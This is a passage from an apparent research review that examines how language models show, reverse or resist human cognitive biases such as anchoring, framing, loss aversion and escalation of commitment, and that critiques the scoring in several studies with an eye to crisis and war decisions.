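Psychologists often attribute human biases such as anchoring to quick, intuitive thinking that deliberation can correct. If working through a problem had the same effect in language models, reasoning models should be less biased than other models, and their bias should decrease the longer they reason.

Kraishan tested this with 30 scenarios from the benchmark, five for each of six biases. He used seven models from the Claude, DeepSeek, Qwen and OpenAI GPT families. Within each family, he compared a reasoning model with a similar model that answers directly, or with the same model with its reasoning switched off. He also limited reasoning to different lengths, from none to 8,192 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. He collected ten answers to each version of a scenario at each setting, making 12,350 calls to the models in total.

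The reasoning models were no less biased than their counterparts. Their answers shifted slightly more, regardless of direction, by an average of 0.031, but the 95 percent confidence interval ran from −0.010 to 0.074, so there may be no difference. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the shifts in any model.

The experiment covered a narrower range of reasoning lengths than its settings did. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within the limits but used only 620 tokens on average at the highest one. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens whether the limit was 1,024 or 8,192. DeepSeek-R1 and the Qwen reasoning model often exceeded the lowest limit and kept reasoning when it was set to off. Kraishan based his analysis on the tokens each model actually used, so the result is sound for the amounts of reasoning he observed, but it is weak evidence about models that reason at much greater length.

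All seven models showed anchoring in the human direction, with an average score of 0.163. The anchoring was just as strong when the models reasoned most. Kraishan also told the models to restate every number in the prompt before they answered. This lowered anchoring on all five items, but only by 0.015 on average, or about a tenth. The p-value was .057, so chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 6 percent of the time. That is just above the usual 5 percent cutoff, so the instruction is promising but unproven.

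### A dispute over direction

The results for the other biases appear to contradict the earlier benchmark. The table compares them with GPT-4o's scores on that benchmark. It also includes confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against an earlier judgment, and availability, the tendency to judge an event more likely because an example comes easily to mind.

| Bias | GPT-4o, Malberg and colleagues | Average of seven models, Kraishan | 95 percent interval for the average |
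|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 0.60 | 0.163 | 0.111 to 0.215 |
| Framing | 0.48 | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
| Loss aversion | 0.62 | −0.586 | −0.914 to 0.031 |
| Escalation of commitment | 0.12 | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | 0.00 | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Availability | 0.13 | −0.035 | −0.068 to 0.005 |

Kraishan concludes that the framing effect is reliably reversed. Loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias also had negative averages in every model, but he does not treat those reversals as established. Each is based on five scenarios, and none passed a test that corrects for examining six biases at once.

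He suggests that finetuning may have made the models overcorrect for human errors. He also lists three differences that might explain why his results conflict with the earlier ones: he averaged ten answers where Malberg and colleagues took one, he used only a few of their items, and his models were newer. He cannot tell which of these mattered.

None of them readily explains the framing result. A model that had learned to ignore the wording would score zero. The models' score of −0.336 means they judged the same performance more favorably when the prompt described it in terms of its failures.

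A simpler explanation may be that the two papers' formulas subtract in opposite orders. Malberg and colleagues multiply k by the control answer minus the treatment answer, while Kraishan multiplies it by the treatment answer minus the control answer. He reports that he applied the benchmark's values of k as specified. If he did not reverse their signs to suit his formula, most of his scores have the wrong sign. For example, a model might show the human pattern by rating a project 6 out of 7 when the prompt gives its success rate and 4 when it gives the failure rate. The difference is 2 in the first formula and −2 in the second, so the same k produces scores with opposite signs.

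This error may not have affected the anchoring score. If the benchmark measures distance from the anchor, k is positive when a bias brings the answer closer to the anchor. A high anchor raises the treatment answer above the control answer, so Kraishan's formula would still give a positive score. A sign error could therefore produce the pattern he found, with anchoring positive and the other averages negative.

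This is only an inference from the formulas, and his code may contain a correction that the paper does not describe. He has released the code and the scored answers, so other researchers can check. Until they do, the negative scores are weak evidence that models reverse human biases. His main findings about reasoning would hold even if the signs were wrong, because they depend on the size of the shifts. But he also found that Claude's and GPT-5.1's scores became slightly more negative with more reasoning. If the signs are wrong, those scores moved slightly toward the human pattern.

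The loss-aversion test has another problem. The model chooses between a sure gain, such as $100, and an even chance of losing $100 or winning more than $200. The two versions differ only in the order of the options. A model that consistently takes the same option, whichever it is, gets an extreme score, so the score reflects the model's preference and not its response to an irrelevant feature.

Malberg and colleagues count a consistent preference for the sure gain as loss aversion because, they argue, the gamble pays more on average. But the gamble pays more only when the possible win is more than three times the sure gain, and their stated design requires only that it be more than twice the sure gain. If a model can choose between a sure $100 and a gamble that can win $250, the gamble is worth $75 on average, so taking the sure $100 maximizes expected value. Even when the gamble does pay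 more on average, refusing it might reflect general risk aversion rather than extra weight on losses.

*The Bias is in the Details* (Knipper, Knipper and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence on framing from a different kind of test. The researchers worked with psychologists on 220 scenario templates and classified each answer as biased, unbiased or unrelated, instead of scoring pairs. In one example, the model chooses between a surgeon with an 11 percent mortality rate and one with an 83 percent success rate. Choosing the second counts as biased, because 89 percent of the first surgeon's patients survive. Across 45 models and 2.8 million answers, between 17.8 and 57.3 percent of answers fitted a bias. According to Kraishan, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than others in that study but showed no comparable gain on other biases. That result cannot settle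 the direction of the effect, since a model that ignored the framing and a model that reversed it would both appear resistant.

### Biased users and attempts at correction

Most of these tests give the model a question with no earlier conversation, whereas a negotiating agent would also read messages from the other side. In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) examined how models answer when the user has just said something biased. They used one language model to write 24,300 biased messages and three others to vet them, then tested eight models on nine of the benchmark's biases. Each model answered with no earlier message, after a neutral message and after a biased one. The neutral message let the researchers separate the effect of having a conversation from the effect of the user's bias.

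For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score, ignoring direction, rose from 0.350 with no message to 0.401 after a biased message, but it rose more, to 0.436, after a neutral one. Six of the eight models scored higher after a biased message than with none. GPT-4o's score did not change, and Claude 3.5 Haiku scored lower.

Which bias the user's message showed made little difference. A message that showed anchoring, for example, did not specifically increase the model's own anchoring, which barely changed with any kind of message. The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a project will take, was the only bias that increased consistently across models. Weerasekara and colleagues suggest that an openly biased statement may prompt the model to resist it, while an unrealistic schedule is harder to notice.

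An increase in these scores does not necessarily mean more bias, because ignoring direction makes erratic answers look biased. In the study by Malberg and colleagues, the program that answered at random had an average score of zero but an average absolute score of 0.54, higher than that of any of the 20 models. The earlier message may have made answers less consistent rather than more biased. The paper is also unclear about its scoring, since its main text uses the benchmark's formula while an appendix describes a three-level rating of 0, 0.5 or 1.

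Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tried to remove biases as well as measure them. They tested three models, using the same benchmark for what they call judgment biases, including anchoring and sunk costs. On average, the models' answers were 2.7 to 7.7 percentage points lower in the treatment version than in the control. This does not support the reversals in the table, because the average combines biases that should raise the answer with biases that should lower it.

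Prompts meant to counteract bias greatly reduced the models' habit of choosing whichever option came first. But they backfired on judgment biases, where the measure of how often the models gave the control answer fell by 4.4 percent. This resembles Kraishan's finding that more reasoning did not help, and suggests that a general warning to think carefully may not protect a model from a misleading number.

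Huang and colleagues then altered the internal calculations of two of the models while they were answering. They measured how internal activity differed between prompts that recommended a mental shortcut and prompts that warned against it, then subtracted that difference. This method, called activation steering, reduced the share of biased responses by 26 to 32 percent. But arbitrary changes to the same calculations also reduced bias, and the changes derived from the prompts did only 1.6 percent better. Steering against judgment biases also lowered one model's score on tests of general ability by 19 percentage points (Qwen2.5-72B). The experiment therefore provides little evidence that the researchers had isolated the source of a bias.

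### Coverage of the hawkish biases

The benchmark was built to test biases that matter in management, so its tests only partly match Kahneman and Renshon's list. The table shows the closest tests and GPT-4o's scores on them.

| Bias on Kahneman and Renshon's list | Closest test by Malberg and colleagues | GPT-4o's score |
|---|---|---|
| Positive illusions | Optimism bias; illusion of control | 0.14; 0.15 |
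| Fundamental attribution error | Fundamental attribution error | 0.18 |
| Illusion of transparency | None | |
| Endowment effect and loss aversion | Endowment effect; loss aversion | 0.06; 0.62 |
| Risk-seeking in losses | None | |
| Pseudo-certainty | None | |
| Reactive devaluation | "Not invented here" | 0.05 |

The scores for positive illusions are small, and one of the tests is questionable. In the test for the illusion of control, the model is given an activity that succeeds half the time and has to estimate its own chance of success as a newly hired supervisor. Any estimate above 50 percent counts as bias. But some versions also describe the model as highly familiar with the activity, which is a good reason to expect better than average results.

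In the test for the fundamental attribution error, the model explains a controversial action twice, once as its own and once as someone else's. Its bias score is highest if it attributes its own action to circumstances and the other person's to character. Knipper and colleagues tested the same tendency under the name "overattribution". In one of their examples, a well-qualified job candidate seems irritable, and the interviewer can either ask what is wrong or conclude that the candidate is a poor fit. Microsoft's phi-4 gave the biased answer to 51 percent of the overattribution prompts, which is little evidence of a bias, since random choice would give 50 percent.

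More detailed prompts reduced most of the biases that Knipper and colleagues studied but increased overattribution by up to 8.8 percent. If the same happened in a crisis, giving a model more background on a rival's behavior might not stop it from blaming the rival's character. But none of their scenarios tested this with governments.

The "not invented here" test is a poor test of reactive devaluation. The model evaluates a proposal from a colleague on its own team or from somebody in another organization, field or country, but none of these outsiders is an adversary. A better test would ask the model to rate the same ceasefire terms when they are attributed to an ally, a neutral mediator and an enemy.

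Neither the 30 biases in the benchmark nor the eight that Knipper and colleagues chose include the illusion of transparency or pseudo-certainty. These studies also don't directly test risk-seeking in losses, but the benchmark has a related test in which the model chooses whether to sell an investment that has gained value or one that has lost value. People tend to sell the winner and hold the loser, which psychologists attribute to reluctance to make a loss final. The models strongly favored selling the loser. On Kahneman and Renshon's account, the same reluctance prolongs wars, so this result suggests that models would accept defeat more readily than people. But ordinary advice to cut one's losses could also explain the choice, and selling a stock is very different from surrendering territory.

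### Problems with the questions

A difference between two answers shows that the model is inconsistent, but not which answer is better. Huang and colleagues still score a judgment answer as accurate when it matches the control answer. No share of a budget is objectively correct for a manager to spend on advertising, so if the model says 40 percent without an anchor and 56 percent with one, 56 percent might be the better choice.

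In some tests, the added feature is arguably relevant to the answer. A manager who is asked "Do you intend to allocate more than 87 percent?" could reasonably infer that somebody considers 87 percent plausible. Tversky and Kahneman avoided this problem in their best-known anchoring experiment by spinning a wheel of fortune to produce the number, so participants had reason to think it was irrelevant. The availability test gives a recent example of an outcome before asking how likely that outcome is, and someone with little other evidence should probably raise their estimate at least slightly.

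Training data may also distort the results. The business details are new, but many of the underlying problems come from famous experiments that may appear in a model's training text. Malberg and colleagues asked other researchers not to train models on their published questions but cannot prevent it. A model trained on text about a test could give the textbook answer and still make the error in an unfamiliar setting.

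Malberg and colleagues and Kraishan both take the direction of each human bias from earlier psychology research, and neither study compares the models with people who answered the same questions. Their results can therefore suggest that a model anchors, but not whether it anchors more or less than a person would.

Most of these scenarios are set in corporate management. *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?* (2025) applies the paired design to software engineering, a setting no closer to war, starting from 16 handwritten tasks on eight biases. Experiments that vary the wording of military scenarios or the opening figure in price negotiations come closer to the decisions that matter in a conflict.

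## Gambles and risky scenarios as tests of loss aversion and framing

The benchmarks in the previous section counted a preference for a sure gain as loss aversion, although general caution would lead to the same choice. Researchers can separate the two by offering a model many gambles with different possible losses and finding the size of loss at which it stops accepting them. They can also put a risky choice in a story, such as one about a border dispute, and describe the outcomes once as losses and once as gains. Recent models mostly treat gambles without a story as arithmetic, but in a story their choices can change greatly depending on which description they are given.

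### Estimating lambda from bets

The simplest method fixes the possible gain and varies the possible loss. *Mimicry without understanding*, which examines whether models copy the loss aversion reported in experiments described in their training data, uses bets that can win $6. Suppose a model accepts an even chance of winning $6 or losing $4, but refuses when the loss is $5. The win is 1.5 times the loss in the first bet and 1.2 times in the second. The ratio at which the model starts refusing lies between these two, so the estimate of lambda is their average, 1.35.

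This method can register slight loss aversion in a model that has none. A model that only maximizes expected value should accept the bet at $5 and be indifferent at $6, where the bet is fair. If it happens to decline at $6, its lambda comes out at (6/5 + 6/6) / 2 = 1.1.

Larger studies fit a formula to many choices at once. The usual one gives the probability of taking the gamble as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−μ(V_gamble − V_sure)))

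The two values come from prospect theory's value function, and μ measures how consistently the model picks the option with the higher value. With a lambda of 1.35 and exponents of 1, an even chance of winning $6 or losing $4 has a value of ½ × 6 − ½ × 1.35 × 4 = 0.3, and declining has a value of zero. A model with a μ of 1 would take this gamble 57 percent of the time, and one with a μ of 10 would take it 95 percent of the time. The researcher looks for the lambda, exponents and μ that make the observed choices most probable.

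Only gambles that mix a gain with a loss can reveal lambda, because when every outcome is a loss, a larger lambda has the same effect as a larger μ. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, ran into this problem when they fitted the standard formula to models' choices. For several reasoning models, the fitted lambda was 1,000, the highest value they allowed. They used a version without lambda for their main results.

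### Nine models tested in 2026

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) tested nine finetuned models in June 2026. They ran each model 30 times on 90 choices between a gamble with even odds and a sure amount, with stakes from £0.20 to £12. In a third of the choices, the gamble could bring either a gain or a loss. Another third involved only gains, and the rest only losses. The models saw each choice in a separate prompt.

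The table gives their estimates of lambda. The exponents also affect how a model weighs a gain against a loss, so the third column combines them with lambda to show how large a win would offset an even chance of losing £5. The last two columns show how often the model gambled when the gamble paid more on average than the sure amount, and when it paid less.

| Model | Lambda | Win that offsets a £5 loss | Gambled when it paid more | Gambled when it paid less |
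|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.88 | £2.50 | 83% | 54% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.03 | £5.60 | 73% | 21% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.03 | £5.10 | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.04 | £5.60 | 97% | 6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1.05 | £5.50 | 94% | 10% |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.08 | £5.30 | 99% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 1.08 | £5.20 | 97% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.19 | £5.50 | 84% | 11% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.59 | £8.70 | 32% | 23% |
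| People (Tversky and Kahneman) | 2.25 | £12.60 | | |

The two models whose choices depended least on expected value had the highest and lowest loss-aversion estimates (lambda). Llama 4 Maverick rarely gambled, whether or not the odds favored gambling. Its lambda of 1.59 means little, because prospect theory, expected-utility theory and expected value all predicted its choices less accurately than assuming a constant probability of gambling. GPT-4o mini took more than half of the gambles whose expected value was below the sure amount.

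The other seven models would all need a win of between £5 and £6 to offset a £5 loss. But Marks and Vollberg drew their amounts from a fixed list with nothing between £5 and £6. A model that took every favorable bet and declined the fair one would have a lambda in the same range, so these lambdas may reflect only a habit of declining fair bets. Marks and Vollberg make the same point about a second task, in which GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 decided whether to buy stocks ahead of news. When the two models considered one stock at a time, they bought almost every stock with a positive expected return and never bought one whose possible gain equaled its possible loss, which is consistent with any lambda slightly above 1.

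Presenting many gambles together had a larger effect on one of these two models, Kimi K2.5. Its lambda, estimated by a slightly different method, was 1.07 with the gambles presented separately and 1.28 with all of them in one prompt. GPT-5 nano's stayed at about 1.01. Most of the possible gains in these mixed gambles were larger than the losses. Critics blame the same imbalance for much of the loss aversion found in people, and it could explain Kimi K2.5's increase, although the experiment did not test this.

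These models are barely loss-averse compared with Brown and colleagues' human average of 1.96, but most are typical compared with the 1.07 that Yechiam and Zeif obtained from the same human data. Only a side with a lambda above 1.5 would refuse the first section's missile exchange, and Llama 4 Maverick is the only one of the nine models with a lambda that high. However, the stakes were small and hypothetical, so the experiment cannot show how the models would treat the loss of a province.

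Marks and Vollberg also asked the models to rate how each outcome would feel, on a scale from −50 to 50. Eight of the nine models rated a £1 gain more strongly than a £1 loss, the opposite of loss aversion. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at about 50 and large losses at about −26. When GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5 rated all the outcomes in one prompt, the asymmetry disappeared for GPT-5 nano and reversed slightly for Kimi K2.5. It was also largely absent from the models' choices, so a model's rating of how a loss would feel is a poor guide to whether it will risk one.

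### Other attempts to fit prospect theory

*Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models coin tosses whose gains and losses covered the same range, which avoids the critics' objection to lopsided lists. The Qwen3 reasoning models it tested had lambdas of about 1 under neutral conditions.

Some lower estimates are less reliable. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) told two small models to act as 400 invented people and asked which sure amounts they would accept instead of a gamble. The average lambda was 1.03 for OLMo 2 7B and about 0.5 for Llama 3 8B, which would mean that losses count half as much as gains.

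Liu and colleagues' printed formula compares the model's answer in dollars with the gamble's prospect-theory value, without converting that value back into dollars. Someone with a lambda of 2.25 and exponents of 1 assigns a sure loss of $100 a value of −225, so the formula predicts that they would consider it equivalent to losing $225. Nobody, however loss-averse, would answer that way. The fitting procedure therefore pushes lambda toward 1, or below 1 if the exponent is above 1. Llama 3 8B had a lambda of 0.5 and an exponent for losses of 1.12, which give a $100 loss a value of about −87. The sample prompt also states the gamble's expected value, which may have led both models to match it.

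### Reasoning models and expected value

Ge and colleagues compared 20 models with 360 people on three pairs of gambles, which they presented as gains and as losses. The models fell into two groups. The choices of the leading reasoning models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had a correlation of 0.86 to 1 with those of a hypothetical agent that always picks the gamble with the higher expected value. For leading models that answer more directly, which the researchers call conversational, the correlation was below 0.5. For people it was 0.14, partly because the researchers chose gambles on which people tend to depart from expected value. Comparisons within model families suggested that training in mathematical reasoning accounts for much of the difference between the two groups of models.

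Reasoning models also scored as almost unaffected by the switch from gains to losses, while conversational models scored as more affected than people. But the score cannot detect risk-seeking in losses. If p_G is how often a model picks one option in the gain version and p_L is how often it picks the matching option in the loss version, its consistency on that pair is

1 − |p_G − (1 − p_L)|

Under the formula, a consistent agent reverses its choice when gains become losses, because the better option becomes the worse one. People who behave as prospect theory predicts also reverse their choices, since they take a sure gain but gamble to avoid a sure loss. If 80 percent of them take the sure gain and 90 percent gamble to avoid the sure loss, they score 1 − |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.9, close to the perfect score of 1.

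People's high score is therefore compatible with a strong preference for gambling on losses. The conversational models' low scores may partly reflect a preference for an option's position, since the order of the options also strongly affected their choices. The leading reasoning models usually chose the option with the higher expected value, for both gains and losses, and this finding is more reliable.

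In another version of the experiment, Ge and colleagues replaced the stated probabilities with lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, so the models had to work out the odds themselves. A list might contain fifteen payoffs of $100 and five of zero. All the models moved away from expected value. The conversational models and most of the smaller reasoning models with public weights moved a long way, while GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only modestly. Governments usually have to judge from precedents without stated odds, so results from gambles with stated odds may make models look more rational than they would be in a crisis.

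### Payne's stories

In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested whether prospect theory describes models' choices in stories. He used GPT-4o, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Three stories were civilian: a business merger, a career change and the last two minutes of a championship game. The other three involved states: a naval crisis over disputed islands, a border dispute and a conflict over a trade route. He also ran the border dispute in French.

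Every story offered three options, with points standing for whatever was at stake. The first guaranteed 0.5 points, the second had a 50 percent chance of 1 point, and the third had a 25 percent chance of 2 points. All three had an expected value of 0.5 points, so a model that cared only about average points would have no preference among them. In the border dispute, the options were to negotiate for half of the disputed territory, match the rival's deployment, or escalate to a full military operation.

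The models made 2,550 decisions in total. Of these, 1,750 came from each model answering each version of each story 25 times, and 800 came from mathematical versions without a story. Payne scored the three options from 0 for the safest to 2 for the riskiest. He measured framing by subtracting the average score in the gain version from the average in the loss version, so a positive number means a model took more risk when facing losses, as people do.

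| Story | Chose the safe option, loss version | Chose the safe option, gain version | Framing effect, lowest to highest of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 8% | 89% | 1.40 to 1.84 |
| Border dispute | 25% | 68% | 0.24 to 0.64 |
| Naval crisis | 24% | 55% | 0.23 to 0.44 |
| Border dispute in French | 25% | 40% | −0.16 to 0.45 |
| Business merger | 66% | 62% | −0.24 to 0.12 |
| Trade route | 88% | 82% | −0.36 to 0.08 |
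| Career change | 87% | 42% | −0.60 to −0.37 |

In the English border dispute, the models matched the rival's deployment 74.8 percent of the time in the loss version and 32.5 percent of the time in the gain version. This 42-point difference is about as large as the 39-point one that Sheffer and Loewen's team found among legislators on the Asian disease problem, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. The effect was statistically significant for every model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

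This choice closely resembles the one behind Fearon's assumption about risk, that a state would not prefer a coin toss for all or nothing to a certain half of the prize. Negotiating guaranteed half of the territory, while matching gave an even chance of 1 point or nothing. The models usually behaved as Fearon assumed in the gain version but chose the coin toss in most cases in the loss version.

Payne's results do not support the claim in his abstract that military scenarios produce far larger framing effects than civilian ones. Averaged across the five models, the effect was 1.67 in the championship game, 0.43 in the border dispute and 0.32 in the naval crisis. The career story had a reversed effect of −0.51, which was also larger in size than either military effect. Payne is more accurate in the body of the paper, where he groups the sports story with the military ones and observes that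 the language of diplomacy seems to restrain models from extreme risks. The two military stories were the only ones in which all five models shifted in the human direction.

### Did the stories change the facts?

A framing effect requires two descriptions of the same situation, but the championship story describes two different situations. In the gain version the score is level, and in the loss version the team is 15 points behind with two minutes left. A coach who wants to win the title should choose differently in each. When the score is level, the safe option guarantees a lead. When the team is 15 points behind, protecting half a point is useless, and the team loses almost nothing if an all-out attack fails. GPT-4o gave roughly this explanation when it chose the attack. The largest effect in the experiment may therefore reflect ordinary good judgment.

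The career story has a similar problem. Its loss version describes an industry with widespread layoffs, while its gain version describes emerging fields with room to grow. A guaranteed job is worth more to someone who may soon be laid off, which could explain why the models chose it more often in the loss version. Payne instead attributes the reversal to the associations of career language.

The military stories come closer to a fair test. In both versions of the border dispute, State B's forces have occupied a region that State A claims, and the opening description of the crisis is identical. But the loss version adds that the land rightfully belongs to State A, which will lose it permanently unless it acts. In the gain version, the rival's aggression provides "justification" for State A to expand its authority. The two versions of the naval crisis differ in nearly the same ways. A leader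 could reasonably accept more risk to recover their country's territory than to exploit a crisis for expansion, because international law and allies treat the two differently. Inaction is also worse when it means a permanent loss.

No option describes an outcome as a loss. The options in the civilian loss versions "prevent" a decline, but those in the military loss versions "secure" territory, which means almost the same as "gain" in the gain version. So the military stories test the effect of a sense of ownership more than the effect of wording. This makes them relevant to Kahneman and Renshon's argument that compromise is hardest when a state regards the whole prize as its own. The models' behavior fits that argument, but an unbiased model could behave the same way if it treated defending territory as more legitimate than taking it.

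A cleaner test would keep the ownership, the threat and the military position the same in both versions of a scenario. If a rival holds 100 villages, one version could describe a treaty as recovering 50 of them, and the other could describe the same treaty as giving up the other 50. The two descriptions of the military options would also have to be equivalent. Any difference between the answers would then come from the wording.

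The points in the military stories are also inconsistent. Negotiation in the border dispute secures half of the disputed territory, worth 0.5 points, so the whole territory should be worth 1. Yet successful escalation, which secures "the entire disputed region", is worth 2. Judged by the description rather than the points, escalation offers a 25 percent chance of the same territory that matching offers at 50 percent. This may help explain why the models escalated only once in 720 valid answers to the three English stories about states. There are other good reasons to avoid escalation that the points leave out, including casualties, sanctions and the risk of a wider war, all of which o3 mentioned in its explanations. Payne interprets the rarity of escalation as the influence of diplomatic language, but the mismatch between the points and the description makes this hard to judge.

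Each version of each story also had only one English wording. Repeating a prompt 25 times shows how stable a model's answer is, but not whether another border dispute would produce the same result. The French translation suggests it might not. Its average effect was 0.19, less than half the English one, and the models escalated 12 times.

### The mathematical versions

Payne gave GPT-4o and o3 the same options in mathematical notation, with no story. The starting point was below zero in the loss version and at zero in the gain version. The framing effect vanished. GPT-4o said it was indifferent 196 times, and o3 said so all 200 times. When Payne required a choice, both models took the sure option in every valid answer. He concluded that the bias is entirely tied to language.

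But the notation defined the value of a change as the change itself, V(Δ) = Δ, and the task was to choose the action with the highest expected value. This rules out both loss aversion and risk-seeking in losses, so the models only had to calculate that all three expected values were 0.5. A person following the same instructions would also be indifferent. The test shows that the two models can do the arithmetic, but it reveals little about what they would prefer if the prompt left out the story and didn't specify how to value the outcomes.

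The forced choices are slightly more informative, because the instructions included no rule for breaking ties. Both models avoided risk when the options were tied, even when their score started below zero. But no outcome lowered the score, so the models never faced a choice between a sure loss and a gamble.

Removing the story also removed everything a leader might care about besides the points. O3 calculated the expected values in about 85 percent of its answers to the military stories, and it still took more risks in the loss versions. Payne sees this as language overriding mathematics, but o3 correctly found that the options had equal expected values, so the mathematics didn't favor either one. In one of the explanations he reproduces, o3 then chose to match the rival's forces, not through a calculation error but on the possibly poor argument that conceding half the area would reward the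 incursion and invite more.

The ties may also explain why Payne found no consistent difference between reasoning models and others, while Ge and colleagues found a large one. A model that calculates has a reason to choose the gamble that is worth more, however the prompt describes it. But calculation doesn't help when all the options are worth the same, so the choice then depends on the story in the prompt.

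### Loss aversion, risk-seeking in losses, or neither

Recent models show little or no loss aversion on bare gambles. It is harder to tell whether they seek risk when facing losses, because Marks and Vollberg do not report the choices that involved only losses separately. Their combined figures suggest that at least two models do seek risk in those choices.

The evidence again comes from ties, where the gamble and the sure amount had the same expected value. Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.3 each gambled on 38 percent of them. In the stock task, 14 percent of the mixed gambles were fair bets. If the proportion was similar in the main task, and ties were equally common among gains and among losses, about 39 percent of all ties involved only losses. Both models' rates are therefore close to what they would be if the models gambled on every tie between losses and played safe on every other tie, as prospect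 theory predicts.

The formulas support the same conclusion. With an exponent below 1 and no lambda, the value function favors sure gains and risky losses. Adding an exponent to expected value greatly improved the predictions for Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4.3. On a measure of fit where lower is better, Kimi K2.5's score fell from 2,055 to 1,352. The exponent did not help for GPT-5 nano, which took only 14 percent of tied gambles. Other mixtures of choices could produce the same totals, but readers can check this because the researchers have released every choice.

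If this is right, some models have the second bias without the first, and it appears mainly when expected value does not clearly favor one option. A model with this bias would rarely lose much money in a casino, but the bias could matter more in a dispute over territory, where nobody knows the exact odds and a settlement may look about as good as fighting.

Payne's military stories cannot show how much the framing would matter, because he never made one option better than the others. A follow-up could keep the even chance of winning all the territory and raise the negotiated share from 50 percent to 55, 60 and 70. If models in the loss version started to negotiate at 51 percent, the framing would only affect choices between equally good options. If they refused to negotiate until the share reached 70 percent, a side that believed the land was its own would be rejecting settlements well inside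 the bargaining range.

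## Sunk costs and anchoring in investment and negotiation tasks

The gambles and stories in the previous section each involve a single decision, with no earlier choice or offer that could influence it. Researchers need tasks with at least two stages to test whether a sunk cost or an opening demand affects a later choice. They have used investments, price negotiations and searches for information.

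### Staw's investment task

The organizational psychologist Barry Staw published the classic test of escalation of commitment in 1976. Participants play a financial executive at a company whose profits have been falling. They study ten years of figures and give $10 million for research and development to one of two divisions, Consumer Products or Industrial Products. They then learn how that division did over the next five years, and divide another $20 million between the two. Other participants make only the second decision, after a predecessor has made the first.

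People were most likely to escalate when they had chosen the division themselves and it had done badly. The comparison tests self-justification more than the effect of having lost money, because the first $10 million is gone in both groups, which differ only in who spent it.

Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, ran 6,500 trials across four versions of the task on o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model. In the 2,000 trials closest to Staw's design, the model divided the second sum as follows.

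| Who chose the division first | Results since then | Average given to that division, out of $20 million |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Bad | $4.65 million |
| A predecessor | Bad | $5.18 million |
| The model | Good | $14.41 million |
| A predecessor | Good | $14.19 million |

The model mostly based its allocations on the results. After bad results, it never gave the division it had chosen earlier more than $8 million, and on average it gave that division about half a million dollars less than it gave one chosen by a predecessor. People show the opposite pattern. But the model may not have given less because the earlier choice was its own. Only the prompts about its own choice included a warning that senior managers were watching and that its job depended on sound judgment, which could have made it quicker to drop a failing division.

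In another 2,000 trials, the model advised a vice president who had made the first investment. It never supported a plan to put more money into a division that had done badly. But after good results, it supported staying with the division in only 5.6 percent of trials and leaving it in 85.8 percent, although it had favored successful divisions when it made the decision itself. Barkett and colleagues may have scored support incorrectly, so these trials add little evidence.

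Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested sunk costs more directly. The study asked gpt-oss-120B, an OpenAI model with public weights, whether to continue a failing project, with and without a sentence about earlier investment. People continue such projects about 35 percentage points more often when they have already invested. The model's rate changed by less than 2 points in all twelve versions of the experiment, including those in which the prompt named the sunk-cost effect. In Bose's framing test, by contrast, naming the effect widened the gap between the gain and loss versions from 2 to 62 points.

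Bose's prompts also stated that the project had poor prospects and that abandoning it was more cost-effective, which makes the test easy. If a model nearly always abandons the project when told this, the test can reveal little of any sunk-cost effect. In a war, the prospects are usually disputed, and that uncertainty gives past losses more opportunity to influence the decision.

One other task may have produced a more human-like result. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reran an experiment in which people keep pursuing a goal long after a better one is available. It reports that a model matched human behavior but may have trained on the original data, which were public.

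### Deliberating peers and a desperate executive

Barkett and colleagues found that escalation depended heavily on the social setting. In each of 500 trials, two models whose first choice had gone badly exchanged three rounds of messages before making the second investment. They escalated in 99.2 percent of trials when they decided as peers, but in only 46.2 percent when one played a vice president who made the decision and the other an assistant who only gave advice.

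The paper doesn't define escalation for these trials. If escalation means giving the failing division more than half of the money, the model never escalated in the trials closest to Staw's design when it decided alone and had chosen that division itself. If giving the division any money counts, the model escalated in most of its solo trials too, and the peers may have behaved the same way.

The published numbers are also inconsistent. The average share of the money going to Consumer Products is listed as 0.462 under the hierarchy and 0.992 among peers, identical to the escalation rates. The average for all 500 trials is listed as 0.487, but two groups of nearly equal size with those averages would produce about 0.73. The escalation rates may have been copied into this column by mistake.

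Another discrepancy could affect the main finding. Barkett and colleagues write that one would expect about 68 escalations in each group if the hierarchy made no difference. But their counts add up to 364 escalations, so the expected number is about 182. Sixty-eight is the expected number of trials *without* escalation in each group. This is probably a slip in the text, but swapping the labels for escalation and non-escalation would produce the same figure, and in that case the peers escalated in less than 1 percent of trials. Someone could settle the question with the public data.

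Even if the labels are right, the experiment has no comparison group in which the pair took over a choice someone else had made. Two copies of a model might agree on whatever one of them suggests first, even without an earlier investment. In Kertzer and colleagues' experiments, human groups were about as biased as individuals, so a rate near 100 percent among pairs of models would need a special explanation.

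In the last 2,000 trials, the model played a finance executive who had championed one division for over twenty years. That division was declining while its rival was gaining. The executive faced a divorce, a child's college fees and possible dismissal, and held stock options tied to the failing division. On average, the model gave that division 68.95 percent of a $50 million budget.

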